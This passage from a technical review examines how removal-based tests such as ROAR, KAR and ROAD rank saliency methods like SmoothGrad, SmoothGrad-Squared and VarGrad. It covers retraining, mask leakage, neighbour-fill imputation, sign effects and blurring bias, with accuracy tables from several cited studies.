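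The surviving tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information about the class, probably because neighbouring pixels are similar. The first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar. A retrained network can learn to ignore the filler colour. Without retraining, a map could score well just because its deletions happen to confuse the network.

### How ROAR works

ROAR (Remove and Retrain) builds the retraining into the test:

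1. Train a ResNet-50 on the original images. For every training and test image, compute a saliency map for the class that this network predicts.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by their scores, and replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new ResNet-50 from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
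4. Repeat the training five times and average the results. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

Hooker and colleagues ran this test on three training sets: ImageNet (1.28 million images), Birdsnap (47,386 images of birds) and Food-101 (75,750 images of dishes). They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels, including the three base methods, each with and without the three kinds of noise averaging. For every ranking, they also ran the reverse test, keeping the top pixels instead of removing them. With five removal levels and three datasets, this produced 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

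Two of the rankings were controls that ignore the network. One was random, and the other came from a Sobel filter, an edge detector that gives high scores to pixels where the brightness changes sharply. A saliency method uses the network's learned weights, so it should beat both.

To check the procedure, Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 16 features, of which 4 were known to be important. They scored several rankings of the features with and without retraining the model. Only the scores with retraining correctly ordered the rankings from best to worst.

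A ROAR score is informative only when compared with another pixel ranking's score at the same removal level, because nobody knows in advance how far accuracy should fall when the truly most important 30% of pixels are removed.

### Results after removing 90% of the pixels

The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, after the top 90% of pixels are removed. All four saliency methods in the table use the raw gradient as their base method.

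| Ranking | Food-101 | Birdsnap | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 84.54 | 66.65 | 76.68 |
| Random | 68.37 | 38.12 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edges | 69.58 | 44.33 | 65.94 |
| Raw gradient | 78.36 | 56.08 | 66.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.14 | 65.02 | 70.10 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.34 | 12.40 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 15.69 | 9.23 | 10.41 |

The raw gradient did worse than random on all three datasets, and SmoothGrad did even worse. On Food-101, deleting the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad use the same kind of noisy gradients, but deleting the pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy to between 8% and 16%. These gaps are far larger than the variation between runs. Hooker and colleagues tested both keeping a random 10% of pixels and removing a random 90%, which are the same operation, and the results differed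 by less than one point on every dataset.

With Integrated Gradients as the base method, the pattern on Food-101 was the same. Accuracy was 80.87% with the single map, 82.90% with SmoothGrad, 27.81% with SmoothGrad-Squared and 25.15% with VarGrad. With Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad helped, lowering accuracy from 75.69% to 69.19%, but it was still no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random with every base method on every dataset. They worked best with the raw gradient on Food-101 and ImageNet, and with Guided Backpropagation on Birdsnap, where both brought accuracy down to about 5%.

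Accuracy after 90% removal depends on what the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels still reveals. It is therefore better evidence about the bottom of a ranking than about the top, which is the part people look at in a saliency map. The results for 10% removal are more relevant to the top, but they are less uniform. On Birdsnap, accuracy fell to 42.88% with SmoothGrad-Squared, compared with 60.11% for random removal. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet (69.35% compared with 72.65%) and Food-101 (79.29% compared with 80.66%). SmoothGrad-Squared still beat random removal on all three datasets, but on ImageNet and Food-101 most of its large lead at 90% came from pixels removed after the first 10%.

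### How much of the gain comes from the sign

When pixels are ranked by signed score, the strongly negative ones in the raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps are removed last. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have no negative scores, so their strongest pixels are removed first.

To measure the effect of squaring alone, Hooker and colleagues squared the single maps of the base methods without adding noise. Squaring ranks pixels in the same order as taking the absolute value. It improved all three base methods, and Guided Backpropagation gained 8.43 points at 90% removal. But the squared maps were only slightly better than random and far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared, so dropping the sign from a single map is not enough to explain SmoothGrad-Squared's gain.

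The rest of the gain does not necessarily come from squaring before averaging, because SmoothGrad-Squared both ignores the sign and prevents opposite gradients from cancelling. Squaring the SmoothGrad map after averaging would remove the sign, but a pixel whose gradients cancel would still score 0. Hooker and colleagues did not test that version, so their results cannot separate the effects of sign and cancellation. SmoothGrad's poor result applies to its signed ranking, while people often look at the absolute values.

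### Keeping the top pixels instead

KAR (Keep and Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues describe in an appendix, keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so here higher accuracy means a better map. With 10% of the pixels kept on Food-101, the order of the methods is almost the reverse of their order under ROAR. The table compares these results with those for ROAR at 90% removal, where only the bottom-ranked 10% of pixels remain.

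| Ranking | Accuracy with only the top 10% left (KAR) | Accuracy with only the bottom 10% left (ROAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.13 | 68.37 |
| Raw gradient | 78.82 | 78.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.30 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 73.05 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 74.24 | 15.69 |

SmoothGrad is best under KAR and worst under ROAR. The same reversal appears on Birdsnap, where SmoothGrad reached 64.64% accuracy with 10% of the pixels kept and SmoothGrad-Squared reached 55.32%. On ImageNet, the ranking of the two methods depends on how many pixels are kept. SmoothGrad led SmoothGrad-Squared by 70.47% to 63.25% with 10% kept, but trailed it by 72.44% to 73.96% with 90% kept.

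KAR's narrow range of scores makes it less sensitive than ROAR, but is not a reason to dismiss its ranking of the methods. Hooker and colleagues discount KAR as "a poor discriminator between estimators" because the methods' scores lie close together. They infer that choosing pixels to preserve is easier than choosing pixels whose loss does the most damage. With 10% of pixels kept on Food-101, the base and noise-averaged methods span about 16 points, compared with about 75 points under ROAR at 90% removal. But 16 points is many times the random variation, so the difference is large enough to rank methods.

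The table gives a better reason for caution. The top and bottom tenths of the SmoothGrad ranking are equally informative to within 0.2 points, and both are far more informative than a random tenth. The raw gradient shows the same pattern more weakly. SmoothGrad puts informative pixels at both ends of its ranking, with less useful ones in between, so a high KAR score doesn't show that it has put the informative pixels at the top. SmoothGrad-Squared does separate informative pixels from uninformative ones, since retraining on its top tenth gives 73% accuracy and retraining on its bottom tenth gives 8%.

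The number of noisy copies may be part of the explanation. Hooker and colleagues used only 15, and they suggest that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may have scored alike because the mean gradients were close to zero. If a pixel's true mean gradient is zero, the average of 15 gradients will still typically differ from zero by about a quarter of the gradients' spread, and its sign will be random. SmoothGrad's highest and lowest scores would both tend to fall on pixels with a large spread, which VarGrad ranks highest. The top and bottom of SmoothGrad's ranking would then look like two samples from the same region of the image. Comparing the masks could confirm this, as could running ROAR with many more copies.

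It is still surprising that the retrained model keeps nearly all its accuracy with a tenth of the pixels. The pattern of deleted pixels might itself reveal the class, and the next section examines this possibility.

### How negative pixels give away the class

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that Hooker and colleagues dismissed KAR because they compared signed and unsigned methods together. ROAR separated these two groups, so it appeared to discriminate well, and KAR looked weak beside it.

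They also explain how surviving negative pixels can help a retrained network. Suppose a visual feature appears in 40% of the images of class A and 80% of those of class B, with equally many images in each class, so that it is evidence for B. A signed map tends to give the feature a positive score in images of B and a negative one in images of A. ROAR then deletes it from the images of B and leaves it in those of A. The feature is now more informative than before, because it occurs only with A and a retrained network can use it to identify A with certainty. Their pictures of handwritten digits show that deleting pixels from a 7 can leave the shape of a 1, and deleting them from a 9 can leave the shape of a 4.

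Cai and colleagues describe a second way for part of an object to get a negative score. A feature may raise the raw score of the correct class but raise the scores of other classes more, which lowers the correct class's probability. Unlike the shared-feature argument, this explanation can't apply to the results of Hooker and colleagues, because they computed their maps from the raw scores before the conversion to probabilities.

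Cai and colleagues repeated both tests on three smaller datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. They trained five networks from scratch for each setting. The figures are accuracies with a tenth of the pixels left.

| Dataset | Random | Raw gradient, top tenth left | Raw gradient, bottom tenth left | SmoothGrad, top tenth left | SmoothGrad, bottom tenth left |
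|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.62 | 94.38 | 88.93 | 97.34 | 89.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.34 | 72.58 | 74.05 | 83.45 | 84.16 |
| STL-10 | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.16 | 62.71 | 65.85 |

The earlier reversal appears again here, with SmoothGrad beating the raw gradient under KAR on all three datasets and losing to it under ROAR on all three. Cai and colleagues prefer KAR, partly because it gives the order they expected from theory, with Integrated Gradients first, then SmoothGrad, then the raw gradient. Matching that expected order is weak support for KAR, and it would be circular to then use KAR as evidence that SmoothGrad is better than the raw gradient.

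They also suggest reading the two tests together. If a method assigns signs correctly, its top pixels should be more useful than its bottom ones. SmoothGrad meets this standard clearly on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 or STL-10. This fits Smilkov and colleagues' observation that the gradient's sign is meaningful for white digits on black but depends on context in photographs.

### SmoothGrad ranked by size

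Another experiment by Cai and colleagues comes close to the comparison missing from the 2018 paper. They averaged the signed gradients, then removed pixels in order of the average's absolute value. To save computing time, they adjusted only the final layer of the original network, using a tenth of the training images, instead of training a new network. In this test, lower accuracy means a better saliency map.

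| Dataset and network | Share removed | Random | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50% | 38.11 | 27.70 | 18.51 |
| ImageNet, SwinT | 50% | 45.39 | 49.23 | 24.14 |
| MNIST, small network | 90% | 32.87 | 22.07 | 23.05 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 90% | 19.12 | 20.04 | 20.30 |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | 90% | 15.30 | 13.20 | 14.50 |

When the ranking ignores the sign, SmoothGrad beats both random removal and the raw gradient by a wide margin on ImageNet, even though opposite gradients still cancel. This holds for SwinT, a transformer, as well as for ResNet50, a convolutional network. The sign was therefore probably a large part of SmoothGrad's failure in the original ROAR results. On the three small datasets, averaging brings no improvement.

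Averaging also helped Integrated Gradients on ImageNet. Cai and colleagues added noise at each point along the path from the baseline to the image. With ResNet50 and 40% of the pixels removed, ranked by absolute value, accuracy was 22.26% for the noisy version and 25.72% for the plain one. With SwinT, accuracy was 38.52% for the noisy version and 54.91% for the plain one, which did worse than the 51.62% from removing pixels at random.

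Adjusting only the final layer brings back some of the ambiguity that retraining was meant to remove, because the earlier layers still process the altered images as ordinary photographs. With a random 90% of pixels removed, the adjusted ResNet50 reached 12.98% accuracy on ImageNet, far below the 63.53% that Hooker and colleagues obtained with full retraining. Much of the lost accuracy in these experiments may therefore occur because the altered images differ from those the earlier layers were trained on. A full ROAR run with SmoothGrad ranked by size would be more convincing.

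### A new network may use different pixels

Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because accuracy is measured on a new network while the saliency map describes the original. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map marks only that pixel. If we delete it and retrain, the new network learns to use the second pixel instead. Accuracy stays the same, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

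A conference reviewer of the benchmark paper by Hooker and colleagues raised a more realistic case. A network has learned to classify handwritten digits using only decoy pixels in the corner of the image. A map that marks only the corner correctly shows what the network uses. But when ROAR deletes the corner and retrains, the new network learns to use the digit instead, so the map scores poorly. A map that marks both the corner and the digit would score better despite being wrong. The reviewer asked for a clearer statement of what ROAR is meant to measure.

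Low accuracy under ROAR shows that the deleted pixels contained nearly all the usable information about the class, but it is weaker evidence that the original network relied on them. Someone who had never seen the network could probably get an excellent ROAR score by outlining the bird in every Birdsnap photograph. The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad is therefore good evidence that they find the informative part of the image. It is also less direct evidence that they are faithful, because an accurate network presumably uses much of that part.

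Accuracy that stays high after retraining is also hard to interpret. The map may not have marked the features the network uses, or it may have marked them while the remaining pixels contain the same information. According to Cai and colleagues, a map must identify all the features relevant to the task to do well on ROAR, including ones the original network never learned to use. They consider KAR less demanding because the marked pixels need only be sufficient for the task.

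### Later retraining tests

Later ROAR experiments mostly confirm that the base methods do badly, but few include noise averaging. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, ran the test on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, training three networks per setting. Removing the pixels that the raw gradient or Integrated Gradients ranked highest left the main object visible, and the retrained network could still recognise it. Coarse maps enlarged to the size of the image scored best, such as those from Grad-CAM, which works from a network's last convolutional layer. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that these smooth maps cover an object completely, while grainy ones leave gaps that the retrained network can use. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, report a general bias in ROAR towards blurry masks, which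 a later section covers.

Results also depend on how the network was trained. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses a ROAR variant called DiffROAR, which compares the predictive value of the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked features. Raw gradients scored considerably better in networks trained to resist adversarial changes to the input than in standard ones. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the advantage was roughly 10 to 30 points at one removal level. The raw gradient's poor ROAR results are therefore partly due to standard training, and noise averaging might help less in robust networks.

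*Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) combines the published ImageNet scores for KAR and ROAR, and ranks SmoothGrad-Squared applied to the raw gradient highest. The comparison leaves out signed SmoothGrad, the method that KAR would help most. Including it would probably not change the top-ranked method, because ROAR scores vary much more than KAR scores. With a tenth of the pixels left on ImageNet, signed SmoothGrad leads SmoothGrad-Squared by 7 points under KAR and trails it by 59 under ROAR.

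Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) did include SmoothGrad-Squared in a later ROAR test, because it had been among the best methods in the original benchmark. Their paper, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, introduced FullGrad, which combines the gradient at the input with information from the network's inner layers. They tested it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using a nine-layer network and three training runs. FullGrad lowered accuracy more than SmoothGrad-Squared, the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM did. Sign also mattered in this test. A simpler version of FullGrad that kept the signs and skipped a rescaling step scored worse on ROAR, although it was better at picking out pixels whose removal turns an 8 into a 3.

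Srinivas and Fleuret call ROAR an approximate benchmark. The retrained network can use visible cues that the original network ignored, and the positions of the missing pixels give it another cue that was absent from the original images.

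## When the shape of the removed region gives away the class

On Food-101, a network retrained on only the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked lowest was nearly as accurate as one trained on whole photographs. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) suggest that results like this can occur because a retrained network can infer the class from the pattern of missing pixels, whatever the remaining pixels contain. They call this class-information leakage and designed a removal test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), to reduce it. On small photographs, the correction moves SmoothGrad from last place to first among maps based on Integrated Gradients, but results on larger images are much less clear.

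### An object on the left or the right

Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is in the left or the right half of an image. A good saliency map marks the object. ROAR replaces the marked pixels with grey, but a network retrained on the altered images can still answer correctly by checking which side the grey patch is on. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives a good map a bad score.

KAR can err in the opposite direction. A map could always give its lowest scores to the top of the image for one class and to the bottom for the other, regardless of what the image contains. KAR removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so the retrained network could identify the class from the position of the remaining pixels. The map would get a perfect score even though it contains no information about which pixels matter.

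Leakage raises accuracy in both tests, so a method whose masks reveal the class should do badly on ROAR and well on KAR, as signed SmoothGrad did in the benchmark by Hooker and colleagues.

The leak can be worse if the experimenter computes each map for the image's true label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that the pixels such a map selects can predict the class better than the whole image does. For example, a blurry photograph that could show a cat or a dog might get a cat-like mask because its label is "cat". The paper also proves that this cannot happen when the map depends only on the image. Hooker and colleagues used the network's predicted class, which depends only on the image, so their masks could make the class easier to read but could not add information that the photograph lacked.

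### Separating the mask from the pixels

The mutual information I(A; B) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. Rong and colleagues use it as a stand-in for accuracy after retraining, because the information available about the class limits how well any classifier can do. With two equally common classes and half a bit of information about the class, the best possible classifier has an accuracy between 75% and 89%.

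Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal and filling. The total information that M and x′ hold about C is the same whichever of the two comes first:

I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(C; x′ | M) is what the filled image adds for someone who already knows the mask. Rearranging gives the decomposition:

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

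outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator

The outcome, which determines how accurate a retrained network can be, combines three terms. Rong and colleagues want to measure only the feature information, which is what the remaining pixel values reveal about the class beyond what the mask reveals. The mask information is what the shape of the removed region reveals by itself. The mitigator is what the mask would still reveal to someone who already has the filled image, and it offsets the mask information when the mask is hard to see.

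A fixed fill colour makes the mitigator vanish. If every removed pixel has the same reserved shade of grey, anyone can read the mask off the image, so being told the mask adds nothing. All the mask information then goes into the outcome. For the left-or-right example under ROAR, with equally common classes, the terms in bits are:

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome |
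|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fill that looks exactly like the background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the removed region is filled with grey, the retrained network can be right every time because it can see the region's shape, which gives away the class. An undetectable fill hides that shape, so the network can only guess and the good map correctly gets a good score.

The decomposition also shows that leakage may explain SmoothGrad's poor ROAR score on Food-101, but not SmoothGrad-Squared's very good one. With a fixed fill, the outcome is the sum of two nonnegative terms, so a low outcome means that both the pixels and the mask hold little information.

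However, the feature information is an imperfect target. Suppose a mask traces a bird's outline and the surviving pixels show its plumage, and either is enough to identify the species. The plumage adds nothing once the outline is known, so the feature information is zero, even though the map kept highly informative pixels.

### How much the masks reveal

Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. They made masks using Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each alone and with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Then they trained a ResNet-18 network to predict the class from the masks, without any pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for the same kind of network on full images.

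They also trained a small network with three convolutional layers to label each pixel as original or filled after a fixed fill, and it made almost no mistakes. So on CIFAR-10, the masks held a lot of information about the class, and the fixed fill hid almost none of it.

The ROAR results for SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients look like those of a network that uses the shape of the removed region to predict the class. Retrained accuracy was 74.94% after removing the 10% of pixels ranked most important and 74.95% after removing the top 50%.

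The same mechanism could plausibly explain SmoothGrad's results on Food-101 in the original benchmark. The mask-only test does not establish this, because it covered only CIFAR-10 and did not include maps that use the raw gradient as their base method.

### Filling the holes from their neighbours

ROAD changes the imputation, the rule that fills in removed pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. On CIFAR-10 the correlation is 0.89 between pixels that share a side and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours. ROAD therefore sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

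removed pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

The method replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, counting direct neighbours twice as much as diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the removed pixel becomes 0.5. When some of the neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, because a network could otherwise learn to detect pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

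The small detection network was much worse at recognising these filled pixels. It was even worse with a third fill, produced by a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce realistic images. But the GAN added new patterns to a dog and left artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. It also needed its own training and tuning, so Rong and colleagues recommend the neighbour fill.

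ROAD also skips retraining and measures the original network's accuracy on the filled images. This avoids relying on a new network that may use different pixels, but the filled images may still differ from those the original network was trained on. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients with half the pixels removed; accuracy on intact images is 84.5%.

| Fill and network | Most relevant half removed | Least relevant half removed |
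|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour, retrained (ROAR and KAR) | 74.95 | 81.34 |
| Fixed colour, original network | 14.67 | 57.59 |
| Neighbour fill, retrained | 67.52 | 81.31 |
| Neighbour fill, original network (ROAD) | 45.63 | 80.97 |

The right-hand column shows how well the neighbour fill reduces the unfamiliarity. When the least relevant half is missing, retraining adds 24 points of accuracy with a fixed colour but less than half a point with the neighbour fill. When the most relevant half is missing, retraining adds 22 points even with the neighbour fill. In that case, the filled images may still be unfamiliar, or the new network may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored.

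Skipping the retraining saves nearly all the computing time. Evaluating one method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Rong and colleagues justify skipping it by comparing how the eight methods ranked with and without retraining. They used rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With a fixed fill, the correlation was 0.15 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.09 when the least relevant were removed first. With the neighbour fill, it was 0.84 and 0.94 respectively.

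Another way to prevent leakage is to choose the removed regions without looking at the map. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divide each image into a fixed grid of patches, delete one patch at a time and record the fall in the class score. They then check whether the patches whose deletion lowers the score most also have the largest totals in the saliency map. These masks are the same for every class, so their mask information is zero. But the test doesn't measure a map's detail within a patch, and it requires further training of the network on images with missing patches.

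### Do the two removal orders agree?

A method that ranks pixels well should do well whichever end of the ranking goes first. Rong and colleagues therefore treat agreement between the two removal orders as a sign of a better test. They ranked the eight methods at each removal level and computed the rank correlation between the orders:

| Dataset and network | Fixed colour | Neighbour fill | GAN fill |
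|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, original network | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

The neighbour fill greatly improves agreement on CIFAR-10. Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may have caused much of the earlier inconsistency. The GAN column makes this less certain, because the GAN hid the mask best but produced less agreement on CIFAR-10 than the neighbour fill did. The GAN's artefacts may explain the lower agreement, but hiding the mask is evidently not enough to make the two orders agree.

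The Food-101 results are weaker still. This experiment used larger photographs and a ResNet-50, and required training more than 1,000 models. The neighbour fill helped when the network was retrained, but without retraining, which is how ROAD works, agreement fell from 0.32 to about zero. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' accuracy curves are often very close on this dataset, so small differences can change the ranking.

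Agreement is also an imperfect measure of a test's quality. Rong and colleagues do not consider perfect agreement desirable, because one method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding important ones. Shanklin and colleagues' example of the three image regions illustrates the same point.

*H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD but reports only the results for removing the most relevant pixels first, on the grounds that removing the least relevant first gives the same results. Rong and colleagues did not find this, even on CIFAR-10. The two orders do sometimes agree. In *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), both gave the same ranking of nine methods applied to satellite images of burn scars, although several of the scores were very close. None of the nine used noise averaging. It is safer to report both orders, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) do in *Spectral Integrated Gradients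 for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, which uses ROAD on ImageNet specifically to check for leakage and also gives a combined score.

### The corrected ranking of noise-averaged maps

On CIFAR-10, the correction changes the verdict on SmoothGrad. With retraining and up to half the pixels removed, the four maps based on Integrated Gradients ranked as follows:

| Fill | Removed first | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
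|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | Most relevant | Base method | VarGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | SmoothGrad |
| Fixed colour | Least relevant | SmoothGrad | Base method | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
| Neighbour fill | Most relevant | SmoothGrad | Base method | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
| Neighbour fill | Least relevant | SmoothGrad | Base method | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |

The neighbour fill leaves the KAR ranking unchanged but overturns the ROAR ranking. The pattern is similar across all eight methods. With retraining, the correlation between the fixed-fill and neighbour-fill rankings is 0.87 when the least relevant pixels are removed first and 0.68 when the most relevant are removed first. This supports Cai and colleagues' view that Hooker and colleagues dismissed KAR too quickly.

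In the table's first row, an ordinary ROAR test, plain Integrated Gradients beats both SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, even though those two had won by more than 50 points on Food-101 in the original benchmark. The squared variants' advantage was already missing on CIFAR-10 before the correction, so the correction can't have removed it. Image size may matter, but this experiment does not test that.

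SmoothGrad's lead over the base method is good evidence that averaging helped Integrated Gradients on this dataset. The two squared variants' low position is harder to interpret because they also discard the sign of each score. Rong and colleagues used the settings of Hooker and colleagues, so their SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps presumably kept the sign. A negative Integrated Gradients score marks a pixel that lowered the class score compared with the baseline. Squaring moves strongly negative pixels to the top of the ranking, and deleting this evidence against the correct class may help the network. Hesse and colleagues also found that signed scores often did better than absolute ones in their patch test.

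The results for Guided Backpropagation are almost the reverse. When ROAD removed the half of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest, the original network's accuracy fell to 64.82%. It fell further, to 59.69%, when ROAD instead removed the lowest-ranked half. With retraining, the two figures were 70.47% and 69.82%, so the ranking was almost uninformative. But SmoothGrad-Squared was among the best of the eight methods when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first.

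The paper contradicts itself about VarGrad on Guided Backpropagation. It first lists VarGrad among the best methods, then says that VarGrad and plain Guided Backpropagation do badly in both orders. "VarGrad" in the second statement may be a slip for SmoothGrad, whose accuracy figures fit the description. Either way, the ROAD results do not support a general claim that SmoothGrad improves a map or that squaring makes it worse, because both effects depend on the base method. Rong and colleagues did not test the raw gradient, the base method in most published SmoothGrad maps.

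### Later ROAD results for SmoothGrad

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that SmoothGrad often scores relatively well on faithfulness tests, including ROAD on climate data, but that these tests give inconsistent results across models, datasets and stages of training.

In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) found hardly any difference between methods when explaining a neural network's predictions of rain over Paris from high-altitude winds. They used 100 episodes of heavy rain and 20 noisy copies of each input. On an adapted version of ROAD, Integrated Gradients scored 0.810, and SmoothGrad and VarGrad both scored 0.809. For forecasts five hours ahead, SmoothGrad did slightly better, scoring 0.757 while the others scored 0.739 and 0.740, but the standard errors were between 0.013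 and 0.018.

They attribute SmoothGrad's limits in this setting to noise moving the highlighted areas around the map instead of just making them brighter or dimmer. Averaging then smears features whose positions differ between copies. The centre of the highlighted area moved by an average of 10 to 15 kilometres with noise that worsened the forecasts by less than 1%.

The most detailed recent results are for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on ViT-B/16 and nine on DeiT-III-B/16, using ImageNet photographs. They measured the probability that the original network gives to the correct class, rather than accuracy. They did not include the raw gradient in the ROAD comparison. The closest method is gradient × input, which multiplies the raw gradient by the pixel values.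 The table gives average probabilities in percent.

| Network and test | SmoothGrad | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, most relevant first (lower is better) | 52.7 | 55.1 | 51.2 |
| DeiT, most relevant first (lower is better) | 51.6 | 64.7 | 61.2 |
| ViT, least relevant first (higher is better) | 65.8 | 79.6 | 83.1 |
| DeiT, least relevant first (higher is better) | 71.1 | 81.6 | 85.6 |
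| ViT, only the top 10% kept (higher is better) | 14.3 | 27.5 | 51.0 |
| DeiT, only the top 10% kept (higher is better) | 13.5 | 29.4 | 49.6 |

On these networks, SmoothGrad's performance under ROAD again depends on the removal order. It beat gradient × input on both networks when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but lost to it by a wide margin when the least relevant were removed first. SmoothGrad came last in the bottom four rows, but seventh of ten and fifth of nine in the top two.

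The sign accounts for some of the differences. Trędowicz and colleagues noticed that removing the lowest-ranked pixels of signed maps could raise the class probability above its value for the unaltered photograph. They attribute this to removing evidence against the class. Methods with meaningful signs therefore benefit when the least relevant pixels are removed first.

The neighbour fill introduces another bias. In a separate check with 100 images and a smaller transformer, Trędowicz and colleagues kept a random 10% of the pixels, scattered evenly across the image, and filled in the rest. The transformer assigned the correct class an average probability of 51.6%, compared with 28.3% when they kept the top 10% according to Integrated Gradients and 13.5% when they kept a single box in the centre. The random pixels did well because the fill can reconstruct much of a photograph from evenly scattered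 points, but not from one compact region, however important that region is.

SmoothGrad's very low scores with 10% of the pixels kept may therefore be partly due to its highlights clustering on the object. Clustering should have the opposite effect when the most relevant pixels are removed first, because the fill easily repairs scattered gaps but not one large hole. Song and colleagues did find that blurring a map usually improves its score with this removal order, under both ROAD and ROAR.

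## Why removal tests favour smooth, block-like maps

Blurring a finished saliency map usually improves its score in a removal test, even though the blur does not use the network. Song and colleagues report this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, first posted in 2023 and revised for a 2026 ICML workshop. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to mark solid regions, so part of their large lead under ROAR could come from the shape of the deleted regions.

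### Processing a map adds nothing about the model

The argument starts from the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that no calculation on a message can increase the information it carries about its source. For example, someone who has only a photograph can crop, sharpen or blur it, but this cannot add information about the scene.

Song and colleagues apply the theorem to saliency maps. Write X for the image, E for the combination of model and saliency method, A for the map, and à for a processed map computed from A alone. They treat E as a random draw from a set of candidates, so information about E is whatever helps to tell which candidate produced the map. For a given image,

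I(E; A | X) ≥ I(E; à | X)

If a better ROAR score always meant more information about the model, no processing of this kind could improve the score. Song and colleagues conjecture that some processing does improve it, and they test this on real images. The two-pixel example below, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen.

Suppose an image has a left and a right pixel, each black or white, and there are two equally common labels. The left pixel matches the label in every image, and the right pixel matches it in 75% of them. One network has learned to use the left pixel and another has learned to use the right. A faithful map marks whichever pixel the network uses. Now process the map by discarding its contents and always marking the left pixel. The result is identical for both networks, so it contains no information about either. ROAR deletes the marked pixel and trains a new network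 on the other one, with these accuracies in percent:

| Original network | Faithful map | Map that always marks the left pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the left pixel | 75 | 75 |
| Uses the right pixel | 100 | 75 |

For the network that uses the right pixel, the faithful map gets the worst possible score, and the fixed map does better despite being wrong, because whoever chose it knew which pixel predicts the label. Knowledge about the task improves a map's ROAR score as readily as knowledge about the network does. Blurring a map also brings in outside knowledge, namely that objects in photographs usually fill connected regions.

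The theorem is less decisive for real maps, because ROAR uses only the mask of top-ranked pixels, not the whole map. Blurring can carry information from the rest of the map into the mask. Take four pixels in a row and a blur that adds half of each neighbour's score to a pixel's own:

| Original scores | Top pixel | Blurred scores | Top pixel after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 4, 3 | 1st | 5, 4.5, 5.5, 5 | 3rd |
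| 5, 0, 1, 0 | 1st | 5, 3, 1, 0.5 | 1st |

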